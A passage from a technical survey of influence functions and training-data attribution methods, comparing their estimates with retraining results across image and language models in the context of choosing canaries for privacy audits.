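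Their measurement could easily miss such a case. They removed random points, most of which a network doesn't need to memorize, and averaged the error over about 6,000 training images. If the linearized output were wrong by 2 on the removed image and exact on all the others, the average error would be 0.0003, which their table would show as 0.000.

The comparison with retraining is also harsher than an audit would be, because the retrained networks had 50% more training than the original, whereas an audit compares canaries that were in or out of the same run. In another experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training once with all the data and once without the point, then added the difference between the two sets of parameters to the original parameters. This cancels much of the effect of training for longer. The correlation with the influence estimates rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST, and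 from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST.

The gaps also depend on the training settings. A stronger penalty on large parameters reduced all five gaps. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

### How long a prediction lasts

Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence functions and concluded that four can be relaxed or repaired. Two of these are convexity and an invertible Hessian, discussed above. The other two are that the path of training doesn't matter and that, as in TracIn, the effects of separate training steps add up. The researchers handle both by following the parameters through every step. They could not repair the fifth assumption, that a small change in the data causes a proportionally small change in the final parameters.

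A change in one training step also changes the gradients in all later steps. Along a direction with curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the difference between two runs by 1 − ηc. Positive curvature shrinks the difference, as long as the step isn't too large, and negative curvature makes it grow. If the curvature stays at −5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the difference grows by 5% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 130 over 100 steps.

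Schioppa and colleagues prove that this growth is at most exponential in the sum of the learning rates. To check whether this limit was far too pessimistic, they tested it on the language model BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews, and on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They continued training from a checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 training points, then compared the parameters. The difference grew exponentially even when both runs used the same random numbers and the same order of examples.

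Schioppa and colleagues then tested how long influence scores remain useful. For each of 32 training points, they reduced the point's weight, continued training and tracked the losses on 16 test points. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon dropped and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions can predict changes in loss over only a limited number of further training steps, and that it is a mistake to judge them by retraining from scratch.

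This is more serious for cross-influence than for self-influence. Two runs trained on a photograph of a cat mislabeled "chair" can have very different parameters and still both predict "chair" for it, because every pass over the data pushes the model towards that label. Nothing comparable keeps the small effect of one photograph on another stable across runs. Schioppa and colleagues measured only effects on test points, not self-influence.

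### A different question or a wrong answer

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why influence scores can disagree. The scores may be inaccurate estimates of the same quantity, or accurate estimates of different ones. The paper defines the quantity a score is meant to estimate by three things: the behavior being measured, the change to the training data, and the process that turns this change into a new model.

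They tested this on a logistic regression trained on 20,000 Fashion-MNIST images. With a penalty on large parameters, the loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the effects very accurately. They ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 other images, and compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
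|---|---|
| Effect on the loss and effect on the correct class's raw score | 0.41 |
| Removing the image and increasing its weight by 0.00001 | 0.98 |
| Removing the image and increasing its weight by 0.1 | 0.77 |
| One gradient step and five gradient steps | 0.96 |
| One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian formula | 0.04 |

Non-convexity can't explain these differences. If the training loss is an average over the images, as is usual, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to 2,000 extra copies of an image, so we would expect the result to differ from removing one. A small change in weight gives almost the same ranking as removal. The last row matters more to an auditor because it suggests that, even in a convex model, gradient-only scores can rank cross-influences very differently from Hessian-based scores.

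Li and colleagues repeated the test on a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The rankings for removing an image and for increasing its weight were almost unrelated, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06. They present this as the same pattern as in the convex model, but the signs of the effects suggest a different cause. The two effects had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of images, while unrelated effects would agree about half the time. The non-convergence gap could explain this. If the network had not finished training, re-optimizing it could have lowered the losses whether an image was removed or given more weight. Flipping the sign of the removal effects, as is usual when comparing the two, would then make nearly all the signs disagree.

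Li and colleagues also show that even a simple measure can answer some question exactly. The plain dot product of two images' features is, up to a constant factor, the exact effect of a single training step on a specially constructed loss. So the defence offered by Bae and colleagues, that the influence estimate accurately answers some question, is sufficient only if that question is useful for the task.

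### Whether an auditor can use the PBRF

An auditor needs to know how a canary's loss depends on whether the canary was in the training data from the start. The PBRF instead describes how a finished model would change if someone made it undo one example. Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't require exact retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the leave-one-out effect is a questionable target, partly because it is sensitive to randomness in retraining. A privacy audit is unusual because its result depends on actual inclusion. But the auditor needs the scores only to select good canaries, and the audit then measures their detectability directly.

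The PBRF can be good enough for ranking training points by self-influence. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set, then ranked every image by how much the PBRF raised the loss on that image. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, and a ranking by influence estimates did about as well. Mislabelled images are often good canaries, so an auditor could use either ranking even if the predicted changes in loss are far from the real ones.

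Influence estimates become unreliable when the network fits its labels too well. For an almost perfectly fitted point, the PBRF may still give a large effect while the influence estimate is close to zero. For a perfectly fitted point, both can be zero because the memorized label remains in the parameters after the point is removed. Dagréou and colleagues' network probably doesn't fit its labels this closely, at least in their main experiments, where most mislabelled canaries went undetected.

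Cross-influence is a harder test because the selection rule treats small values as evidence that two canaries don't interfere. The MNIST correlations above concern the effect of one image on another, but they aren't evidence that small estimates correspond to small effects in a new training run. Random pairs are a difficult case, though, because their true effects are so small that chance differences between runs can easily hide them. Choosing different canaries wouldn't remove those differences, but it can avoid systematic overlap, such as two similar cats both labelled "chair".

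Damped influence scores should detect this kind of overlap, because undoing the training on one photograph also changes the prediction on the other. A large cross-influence is therefore a good reason to drop one of the canaries. A small cross-influence is much weaker evidence that the two are independent, especially if the network has already memorized both labels and the gradients on both photographs are close to zero.

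## How influence estimates compare with retraining

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove the training point, retrain the model and measure how much the loss changes. For neural networks, the correlations between estimated and actual changes range from less than 0.1 to 0.97. Some of this spread comes from differences between the networks, and some from differences in how researchers ran the test.

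### How a retraining test works

Most tests follow the same steps:

1. The researchers train a model and choose a test point, often one with a high loss.
2. They estimate the influence of every training point on the loss of that test point.
3. They choose some training points, often the 40 or 100 with the largest estimates, and retrain the model without each one in turn.
4. They correlate the estimated changes in the test point's loss with the actual ones.

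Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rankings. Suppose the estimates for five training points are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the actual effects are 9, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Pearson correlation is 0.77, but the Spearman correlation is 0. Without the first point, both are −1, so a single very influential point can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the estimates rank the other points in reverse order. Neither coefficient changes if every estimate is ten times too small.

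The correlation also depends on which training points are chosen. Points with large estimates usually give better correlations because their effects tend to stand out from chance differences between runs. But choosing only these points excludes any point whose estimate is wrongly close to zero, like point C in the regression example, so the comparison misses the worst errors.

Retraining can begin from random parameters (a cold start) or from the trained model (a warm start). A warm start takes much less compute, and it favours the influence estimate because the model is more likely to stay in the same valley of the loss surface. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found similar correlations for both, though Bae and colleagues later measured a large gap between them for a ResNet.

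### From small networks to ImageNet

Koh and Liang reported an early success with a convolutional network of only 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. For a misclassified test image, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps from the trained parameters. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, even though the original training had not converged and they had to add damping to make the Hessian positive definite. The test was favourable because the network was tiny, retraining started from the trained parameters, and only the largest estimates were checked.

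Basu and colleagues tried the same approach on a range of networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. Their network had one hidden layer of five units, so they could invert the exact Hessian and rule out solver error. They took the test flower with the highest loss and removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time, training for 7,500 more steps after each removal. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping, and the correlation was 0.51.

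Influence estimates matched retraining less closely in larger networks. When Basu and colleagues increased the width from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell considerably as they added layers, up to a depth of eight. Beyond five layers, the formula was particularly bad at predicting which removals would change the parameters most. The loss's maximum curvature rose with depth, which they think partly explains the errors. Replacing the exact inverse with an approximate solver lowered the correlation only slightly.

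Basu and colleagues found that the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results on a network like Koh and Liang's ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. The correlation dropped sharply when they removed training images near the 30th percentile of influence scores instead of the top 100.

For larger networks, they removed the 40 most influential images for each of two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. These are the Spearman correlations, with weight decay except in the last column:

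| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

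With 40 removals, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance, and most of the MNIST values for the larger networks are below that. Each correlation also depends on a single test image, so small differences between networks mean little. LeNet's 0.51 on MNIST is much lower than its Pearson correlation of 0.83.

Weight decay is often recommended to make influence estimates more accurate, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for three of the five networks were better without it. The estimates were generally better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks have less spare capacity on the harder dataset.

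On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and two random test images, and removed the 50 most influential training images for each. All the correlations were below 0.15. But when they trained the original model for two more passes with no images removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Removing one image out of 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect than that, so the test couldn't measure the true effects or show whether the estimates were wrong. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

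### Problems with the test itself

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They noted that Basu and colleagues had not reported any statistical tests. Unlike in the original experiments, Epifano and colleagues removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss instead of those with the highest influence, and retrained only the top layer.

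The two groups agree about larger networks. Epifano and colleagues tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a significant correlation between influence estimates and retraining results only for the small network on MNIST. They attribute the other results to the warm-start procedure. On MNIST, the test loss jumped during retraining, which suggests that the model had moved away from its original minimum and could no longer be fairly compared with the original.

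A high correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss can also mislead. Epifano and colleagues show two networks that each have a Spearman correlation of 0.85. For the network trained on Iris, the estimates follow the actual changes closely except in scale, but for the one trained on MNIST, many estimates are far off.

Even a cold start may not give a stable answer to compare with. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. They computed the effect of every training image on every test image, then changed one detail of the training and did it again. The Pearson correlations between the two sets of results were:

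| What changed | Leave-one-out effects | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Order of the data | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Batch size | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

If chance effects in different runs are independent, a correlation of 0.04 between two retrainings means that even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate at only √0.04 = 0.2 with the effects from a single run. A low correlation between influence estimates and the effects from one retraining per point is therefore weak evidence against the estimates.

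The task probably exaggerates the problem. The networks were 95% to 100% accurate, so removing one of 1,000 images hardly affects most test images and the differences are mostly noise.

A stable method can also be inaccurate. The cosine between two points' gradients was even more stable than TracIn, with a correlation of 0.96 across starting parameters, but K and Søgaard found it to be one of the worst methods for detecting training images that an attacker had corrupted.

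### Removing many texts from a language model

A single training text has very little effect on a language model, so researchers usually change many at once when they test influence estimates by retraining. The linear datamodeling score is a common measure for these tests. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it with 100 GPT-2 models, each trained on a random half of a small collection of Wikipedia articles. For each test passage, the sum of the influence scores of the texts in a half is used to predict how well the model trained on that half will do. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual losses across the 100 models.

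If the texts' effects add up and training has no randomness, this is roughly the same as correlating the estimated and true effects of individual texts, but it is much less sensitive to noise. With 5,000 texts whose effects are similar in size but mixed in sign, the total typically varies between random halves by about 35 times the effect of one text.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure to test how compressing gradients affects influence scores for GPT-2 small. The scores predicted the retrained models' outputs much better when each compressed gradient kept more numbers. A curvature approximation that used far fewer directions did almost as well as the full one.

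### Finding the texts that taught a pattern

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests of how well a method predicts the outputs of retrained models from tests of whether it finds the training texts known to be responsible for an output. The paper's own benchmark is of the second kind. It uses invented facts, so a model can only have learned each one from the documents that state it.

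Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on real text, using 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and checked the right answer by retraining. They studied four grammatical patterns, one of which is that words like "anymore" usually need a negation. When they removed all sentences with this pattern from the largest training set and retrained, accuracy on the pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

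They then kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Each test sentence has an ungrammatical counterpart, and they ranked 5 million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. They did the same for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. The share of its top ten sentences that contained the right pattern was up to 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", up to 51% for the pattern with "anymore" and for certain questions, and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best method reached at most 35%. Gradients without curvature consistently did worst.

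A simple keyword search found reflexives perfectly and did as well as the best influence method on the questions, but it did worse everywhere else. Reflexives are easy to find this way because the two versions of a test sentence differ only in a word like "himself" or "herself".

Many of the other top sentences were plausibly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The test doesn't show whether these sentences mattered, because Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without them. They also used only one random seed for each size of training set.

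*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checks its influence estimates by retraining, using 270 models with different groups of sentences removed from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the scores predict how large the effect of removal will be. The models were also small, with only 67 million parameters.

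### Changing the fine-tuning data of larger models

Results for larger models have been less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on harmless examples mixed with 20 answers to harmful requests. Llama2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests after training on such a mixture, but only 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the 20 answers caused the increase.

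When half the examples were harmful, the example with the highest estimated influence on a harmful response from Llama2 was itself harmful at least 92% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, this fell to 7% or less, while picking at random would give 8%. The best result for Mistral was 21%. Ranking examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations gave at least 96% for both models. An inaccurate Hessian can't be the only cause of the failure, because gradients without a Hessian also failed. However, the similarity method has an advantage in this test, since harmful requests resemble one another.

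In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove unwanted habits from OLMo-3 7B by deleting the fine-tuning examples responsible for them. They ranked about 25,000 examples for each of seven behaviours, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples, whether they ranked the examples with EK-FAC or other methods. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Removing the top 10% did not make the model say things like "your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording.

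Poor rankings may not explain this. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced these behaviours, and Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of them before fine-tuning. If so, there is no small set of responsible examples to find.

They also ran a test where they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then removed 6,000 examples according to each method:

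| Method | Financial examples removed | Bad answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Model's internal activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the financial examples than the activation-based method, but removing the examples it chose helped much less. It therefore did poorly at finding the examples that mattered most, even though the data contained a clear cause.

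In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the content of influential examples is more useful than changing their weight. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to estimate which examples most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted these examples (2.5% of the training data), doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers. Deleting and reweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weight by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting the answers had strong effects in the intended direction, much stronger than rewriting random examples did.

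They saw a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2. These are the scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The original model scored 0.841, and "influential" means the examples that EK-FAC identified as most helpful for refusing:

| Change to the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
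|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting the influential ones, and doubling the weight of the influential ones also lowered the score, although it should have raised it. Only rewriting the answers to comply with the requests made a large difference. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting the answers in random examples worked almost as well as rewriting those in influential ones (0.346, compared to 0.334).

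Rewriting an answer replaces its gradient with a different one, so it doesn't test influence functions' predictions. The success of rewriting suggests that influence scores can find examples on a relevant topic. Deletion is more relevant for an audit.

### Effects on the removed point and on other canaries

Nearly all of these tests measure effects on new inputs, not on the removed point itself or on other selected points.

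Koh and Liang used self-influence in one experiment. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression to recognize spam, and inspected the emails in order of self-influence. This found the wrong labels faster than inspecting the emails with the highest loss first. But they did not check the ranking by retraining without each email. The mislabelled images that Rubinstein and Hopkins inserted, described earlier, are a closer test of self-influence, though also in a convex model. Meeus and colleagues measured the effects of training records on themselves and on one another in a neural network, but had no Hessian-based scores to compare them with.

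Self-influence should be easier to test than influence on new inputs because the effects are larger. If removing a canary lowers the probability of its label from 80% to 1%, its loss rises by 4.4, far more than the 0.68 that extra training alone caused in the ImageNet test. But the test would have to differ from the usual procedure by retraining from scratch, because a warm start can leave a memorized label in place, and by including points with low estimates.

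The comparison with retraining should also cover how removing one training point changes the loss on another. K and Søgaard draw an example in which removing one point barely moves the boundary between two classes, while removing another moves it a lot. The loss on the first point then depends more on the second point than on the first point itself.

Correlation is the wrong measure for cross-influence. The selection rule gives priority to pairs with small estimates, and the results of Basu and colleagues for images near the 30th percentile suggest that rankings of small estimates are unreliable. That may not matter to an auditor, who needs to know only that the actual effects are tiny, not which is larger.

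Training on random subsets can measure cross-influence only when it is large enough. Suppose 1,000 models are each trained on a random half of the canaries, and a canary's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing its average loss in the roughly 500 models that include a second canary with its average in the 500 that don't gives the second canary's influence on the first, with a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to find near-duplicates, but not to measure the weak overlaps of ±0.03 in the earlier example, which together added as much noise as one near-duplicate.

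The combined effect of the weak overlaps is easier to measure. An auditor could train one group of models on the same canaries with different random seeds, and another group on a different random half of the canaries each time. Among the models that include a given canary, any extra variance of its loss in the second group comes from the other canaries.

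## Methods that follow the training run instead of the final curvature

Unrolling uses the whole training run, while an influence function uses only the final parameters. Unrolling lowers the weight of one training point slightly in every update and tracks how the change carries through later updates to the final loss. It doesn't need training to have reached a minimum, and it doesn't invert a Hessian.

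### Two steps of gradient descent

In the one-parameter model with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 9, the total loss has slope 4θ − 12. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps, each moving θ by −0.05 times the slope. Then θ reaches 0.6 and then 1.08, far short of the minimum at 3.

Let t again be the fraction of the 9 that is gone, and let r be the rate at which θ changes with t. At the start r is 0, because the starting point doesn't depend on the data. Each step then updates r:

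new r = (1 − 0.05 · 4) · old r + 0.05 · (slope of the loss on 9)

The part with the old r carries over the change from earlier steps, which the curvature of 4 shrinks by a fifth. The rest is the direct effect of giving the 9 less weight in this step. The loss on 9 has slope −9 at θ = 0 and −8.4 at θ = 0.6, which gives:

| Step | θ with all four numbers | r | θ without the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
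| 1 | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.08 | −0.78 | 0.28 |

Unrolling predicts that removing the 9 moves the final θ by −0.78, and the true shift is −0.80. The loss on 9 has slope −7.92 at the final θ, so the predicted rise in that loss is 0.78 · 7.92 = 6.2. The true rise is 6.7. The influence formula, which assumes that training has finished, gives 15.7.

In a network, r has one entry per parameter, and the Hessian of the loss on the current batch replaces the 4. The last term appears only in steps whose batch contains the removed point.

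### Which failures unrolling avoids

Unrolling starts and stops where the real training did, so early stopping causes no error and there is no warm-start gap. A flat direction leaves r unchanged, while negative curvature makes it grow, as the difference between two real runs would at first. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adds that unrolling can account for the optimizer, the learning rate schedule and the stage of training at which a point appeared.

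However, unrolling doesn't solve the problem of memorized labels. In the earlier example, the canary is the only training point that affects a parameter b, which starts at 0 and fits the canary's label at 2. With the loss ½(b − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.1, b reaches 1.30 after 10 steps. Removing the canary would therefore lower b by 1.30, but unrolling predicts a drop of 0.77. After 100 steps, removing it would lower b by almost 2, but the predicted drop is 0.0006. The prediction is too small because it uses a derivative, which describes the effect of slightly reducing the canary's weight, and the model still memorizes a canary with slightly less weight, just a little later.

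TracIn is much more accurate on this example. It sums the squared gradients along the run without shrinking the earlier ones, and after 100 steps the sum is 2.1, close to the true rise in loss of 2. This fits TracIn's results in Schioppa and colleagues' longer training runs.

### Memory and time

The calculation can run forwards or backwards through the training steps. The forward method, described above, follows one training point and gives its effect on every final loss. It takes one Hessian-vector product per step and little memory. The backward method starts with the gradient of one final loss and passes it through the steps in reverse, which gives the effect of every training point on that loss.

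The backward calculation needs the parameters from every training step. For a network with 10 million parameters and 2,000 training steps, storing them takes 80 gigabytes. As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to had 300,000 parameters.

The REPLAY algorithm, published in 2025, uses extra computing time to save memory. According to *GUILD* (2026), it saves only some checkpoints and re-runs the updates from the nearest earlier one to recover the parameters in between. For a run of T steps, it stores about log T states and takes on the order of T log T training steps.

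### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues avoid most of this cost with an approximation called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments, usually three, and treats the Hessian and the gradients as constant within each one, using averages over saved checkpoints. Along a direction with curvature c, following a point through K steps with learning rate η then amounts to multiplying its gradient by

(1 − e^(−ηKc)) / c

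If the direction is steep or the segment is long, this is close to 1/c, as in the influence formula. If the direction is nearly flat, it is close to ηK, the sum of the learning rates. In between, it is roughly 1/(c + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so a damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

This gives a principled value for damping, which people otherwise have to tune by hand. In the earlier example with points A and B, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to a damping of 0.1, which ranks B first. With 10,000 steps at the same learning rate, the damping is 0.001, which ranks A first because A's gradient lies along a direction so flat that the model needs thousands of steps to move far in it.

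Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. They computed linear datamodeling scores from random halves of the data, averaging the outputs for each half over several retrainings. These are the scores for a small fully connected network on a tenth of Fashion-MNIST:

| Method | Scores from one model | Scores averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
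| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Unrolling with the Hessian set to zero | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Feldman and Zhang's random-subset method scored only 0.11 here with 512 training runs. An auditor checking cross-influence this way may need many more.

SOURCE had its clearest advantage in settings where influence functions should struggle. When Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels and trained for only three passes, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. SOURCE also did best when they trained on one dataset and then another, and asked how the first had affected the final model. An exception was a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE did not have the highest score after averaging over ten models.

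With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions. All methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single point, which Bae and colleagues attribute to noise in the retraining. Their tests concern predictions on other data, so they don't show how well SOURCE would rank points by self-influence or select canaries.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of one final loss with respect to the weights on the training points. It fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that these weights completely determine the final model. It then uses REPLAY to compute the derivative for all the weights at once. Boglioni and colleagues' metagradient canaries rely on the same kind of derivative, taken with respect to pixels.

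When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9 with the same random choices, the losses MAGIC predicted had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights, the correlation was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC accurately predicted both the order and the size of the changes. Its accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because it relies on a derivative, which is accurate only for small changes.

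The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because EK-FAC and TRAK don't follow the particular training run. They can't predict effects that depend on that run's randomness, and these misses count as errors in the test.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out what the model learned in those steps.

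A one-run audit with 1,000 canaries among 50,000 images leaves out about 500 images, or 1% of the training set, which is the fraction MAGIC handles best. But auditors choose canaries for their large effects, and a derivative is less reliable for such images than for random ones.

### One pass for every loss

One backward pass gives the effect of every training point on one loss, which suits applications with a single target. *GUILD*, for example, uses MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to collect for training a robot, based on one overall measure of performance.

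Selecting canaries requires the loss on every candidate, and exact unrolling needs a separate backward pass for each one. On CIFAR-10, each pass takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU. The 10,000 candidates that Dagréou and colleagues consider would take 2,500 GPU hours. Retraining the network without each candidate, using the same random choices, would take only 500 to 830 hours and would give the true effects instead of estimates. For a full table of self- and cross-influence, exact unrolling therefore takes more GPU time than the retraining it is meant to replace.

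An influence table computed by unrolling isn't symmetric either. In the two-step example, removing the 9 changes the loss on the 0 by an estimated −0.84, but removing the 0 changes the loss on the 9 by −0.24. The noise in a canary's score comes from the other canaries' effects on it, so an auditor would have to change the selection rule to use effects in that direction.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can differentiate a weighted sum of many losses as easily as a single loss. They run a limited number of these passes on well-chosen sums, add a forward pass for each, and estimate every row of the table by combining the results.

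They developed two versions. MAGE tries to reproduce the numbers in the table, which makes losses with large influences count most. SPELL gives every loss equal importance and tries to predict retraining. For 500 test examples, with 1% of the training data removed, the correlations with retraining were:

| Method | Backward passes | ResNet-9, 10 million parameters | Language model, 92 million parameters |
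|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

A fifth of the passes thus gives about half of the accuracy. MAGE reproduces the ResNet-9 table well overall, with an error of 16% at 100 passes, but this is little evidence that most of the rows are accurate. In a table for 1,000 test images, a quarter of the rows accounted for over 99% of the total squared size, and the length of an image's own loss gradient predicted the size of its row almost perfectly. An image that the model already fits has a tiny gradient and so a tiny row, which is the same problem that arises with memorized labels.

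Canaries are particularly difficult for sketching because it saves work when many losses depend on the training data in similar ways, and an auditor wants canaries whose losses depend on it in different ways. If 1,000 canaries were perfectly independent and equally memorable, the table of their influences on one another would have equal numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No combination of 100 passes could capture more than a tenth of the sum of its squared entries. Chen and colleagues used only held-out examples as targets, so they didn't test self-influence.

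### A different seed gives a different model

MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one particular run. But an auditor selects canaries before the audit, and the canaries have to work in a new run with different random choices. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would give a more suitable estimate, but would take several times as much compute.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* includes this randomness in its definition of influence. Training on a dataset draws one model from a distribution of possible models, and removing a point changes that distribution. This can alter the average loss, the spread of the losses or the whole shape of their distribution. In a small regression example, removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. The paper also used influence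 functions to find MNIST images whose removal would change the spread of an output but barely change its average, and confirmed the result by retraining.

The paper attributes low correlations between influence estimates and single retrainings mainly to the randomness of training.

The paper also derives influence functions without assuming convexity. It considers stochastic gradient descent with learning rates that shrink towards zero and have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. If the run settles into a local minimum, the unrolled derivative approaches H⁻¹∇ℓ(z′), with the inverse taken only over the directions with curvature, plus a component in the flat directions. If the run ends at a saddle point, the derivative should grow without limit.

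The proof also assumes that the gradient of the removed point has no component in the flat directions, that nonzero curvatures aren't arbitrarily close to zero, and that training that starts near a minimum converges quickly enough. In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolling and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training.

One can therefore approximate the models that training without z′ would produce by training several models on all the data and adding the influence step to each. This shifts each model within its own valley, so the shifted models won't show it if removing a canary makes training more likely to end in a different valley. The paper's experiments don't include canary selection.

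### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two training points that have the same average effect on a model's accuracy. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1% in a tenth of the runs. This difference matters for an audit with a single run, because a canary that the model memorizes in only one run out of ten will usually go undetected.

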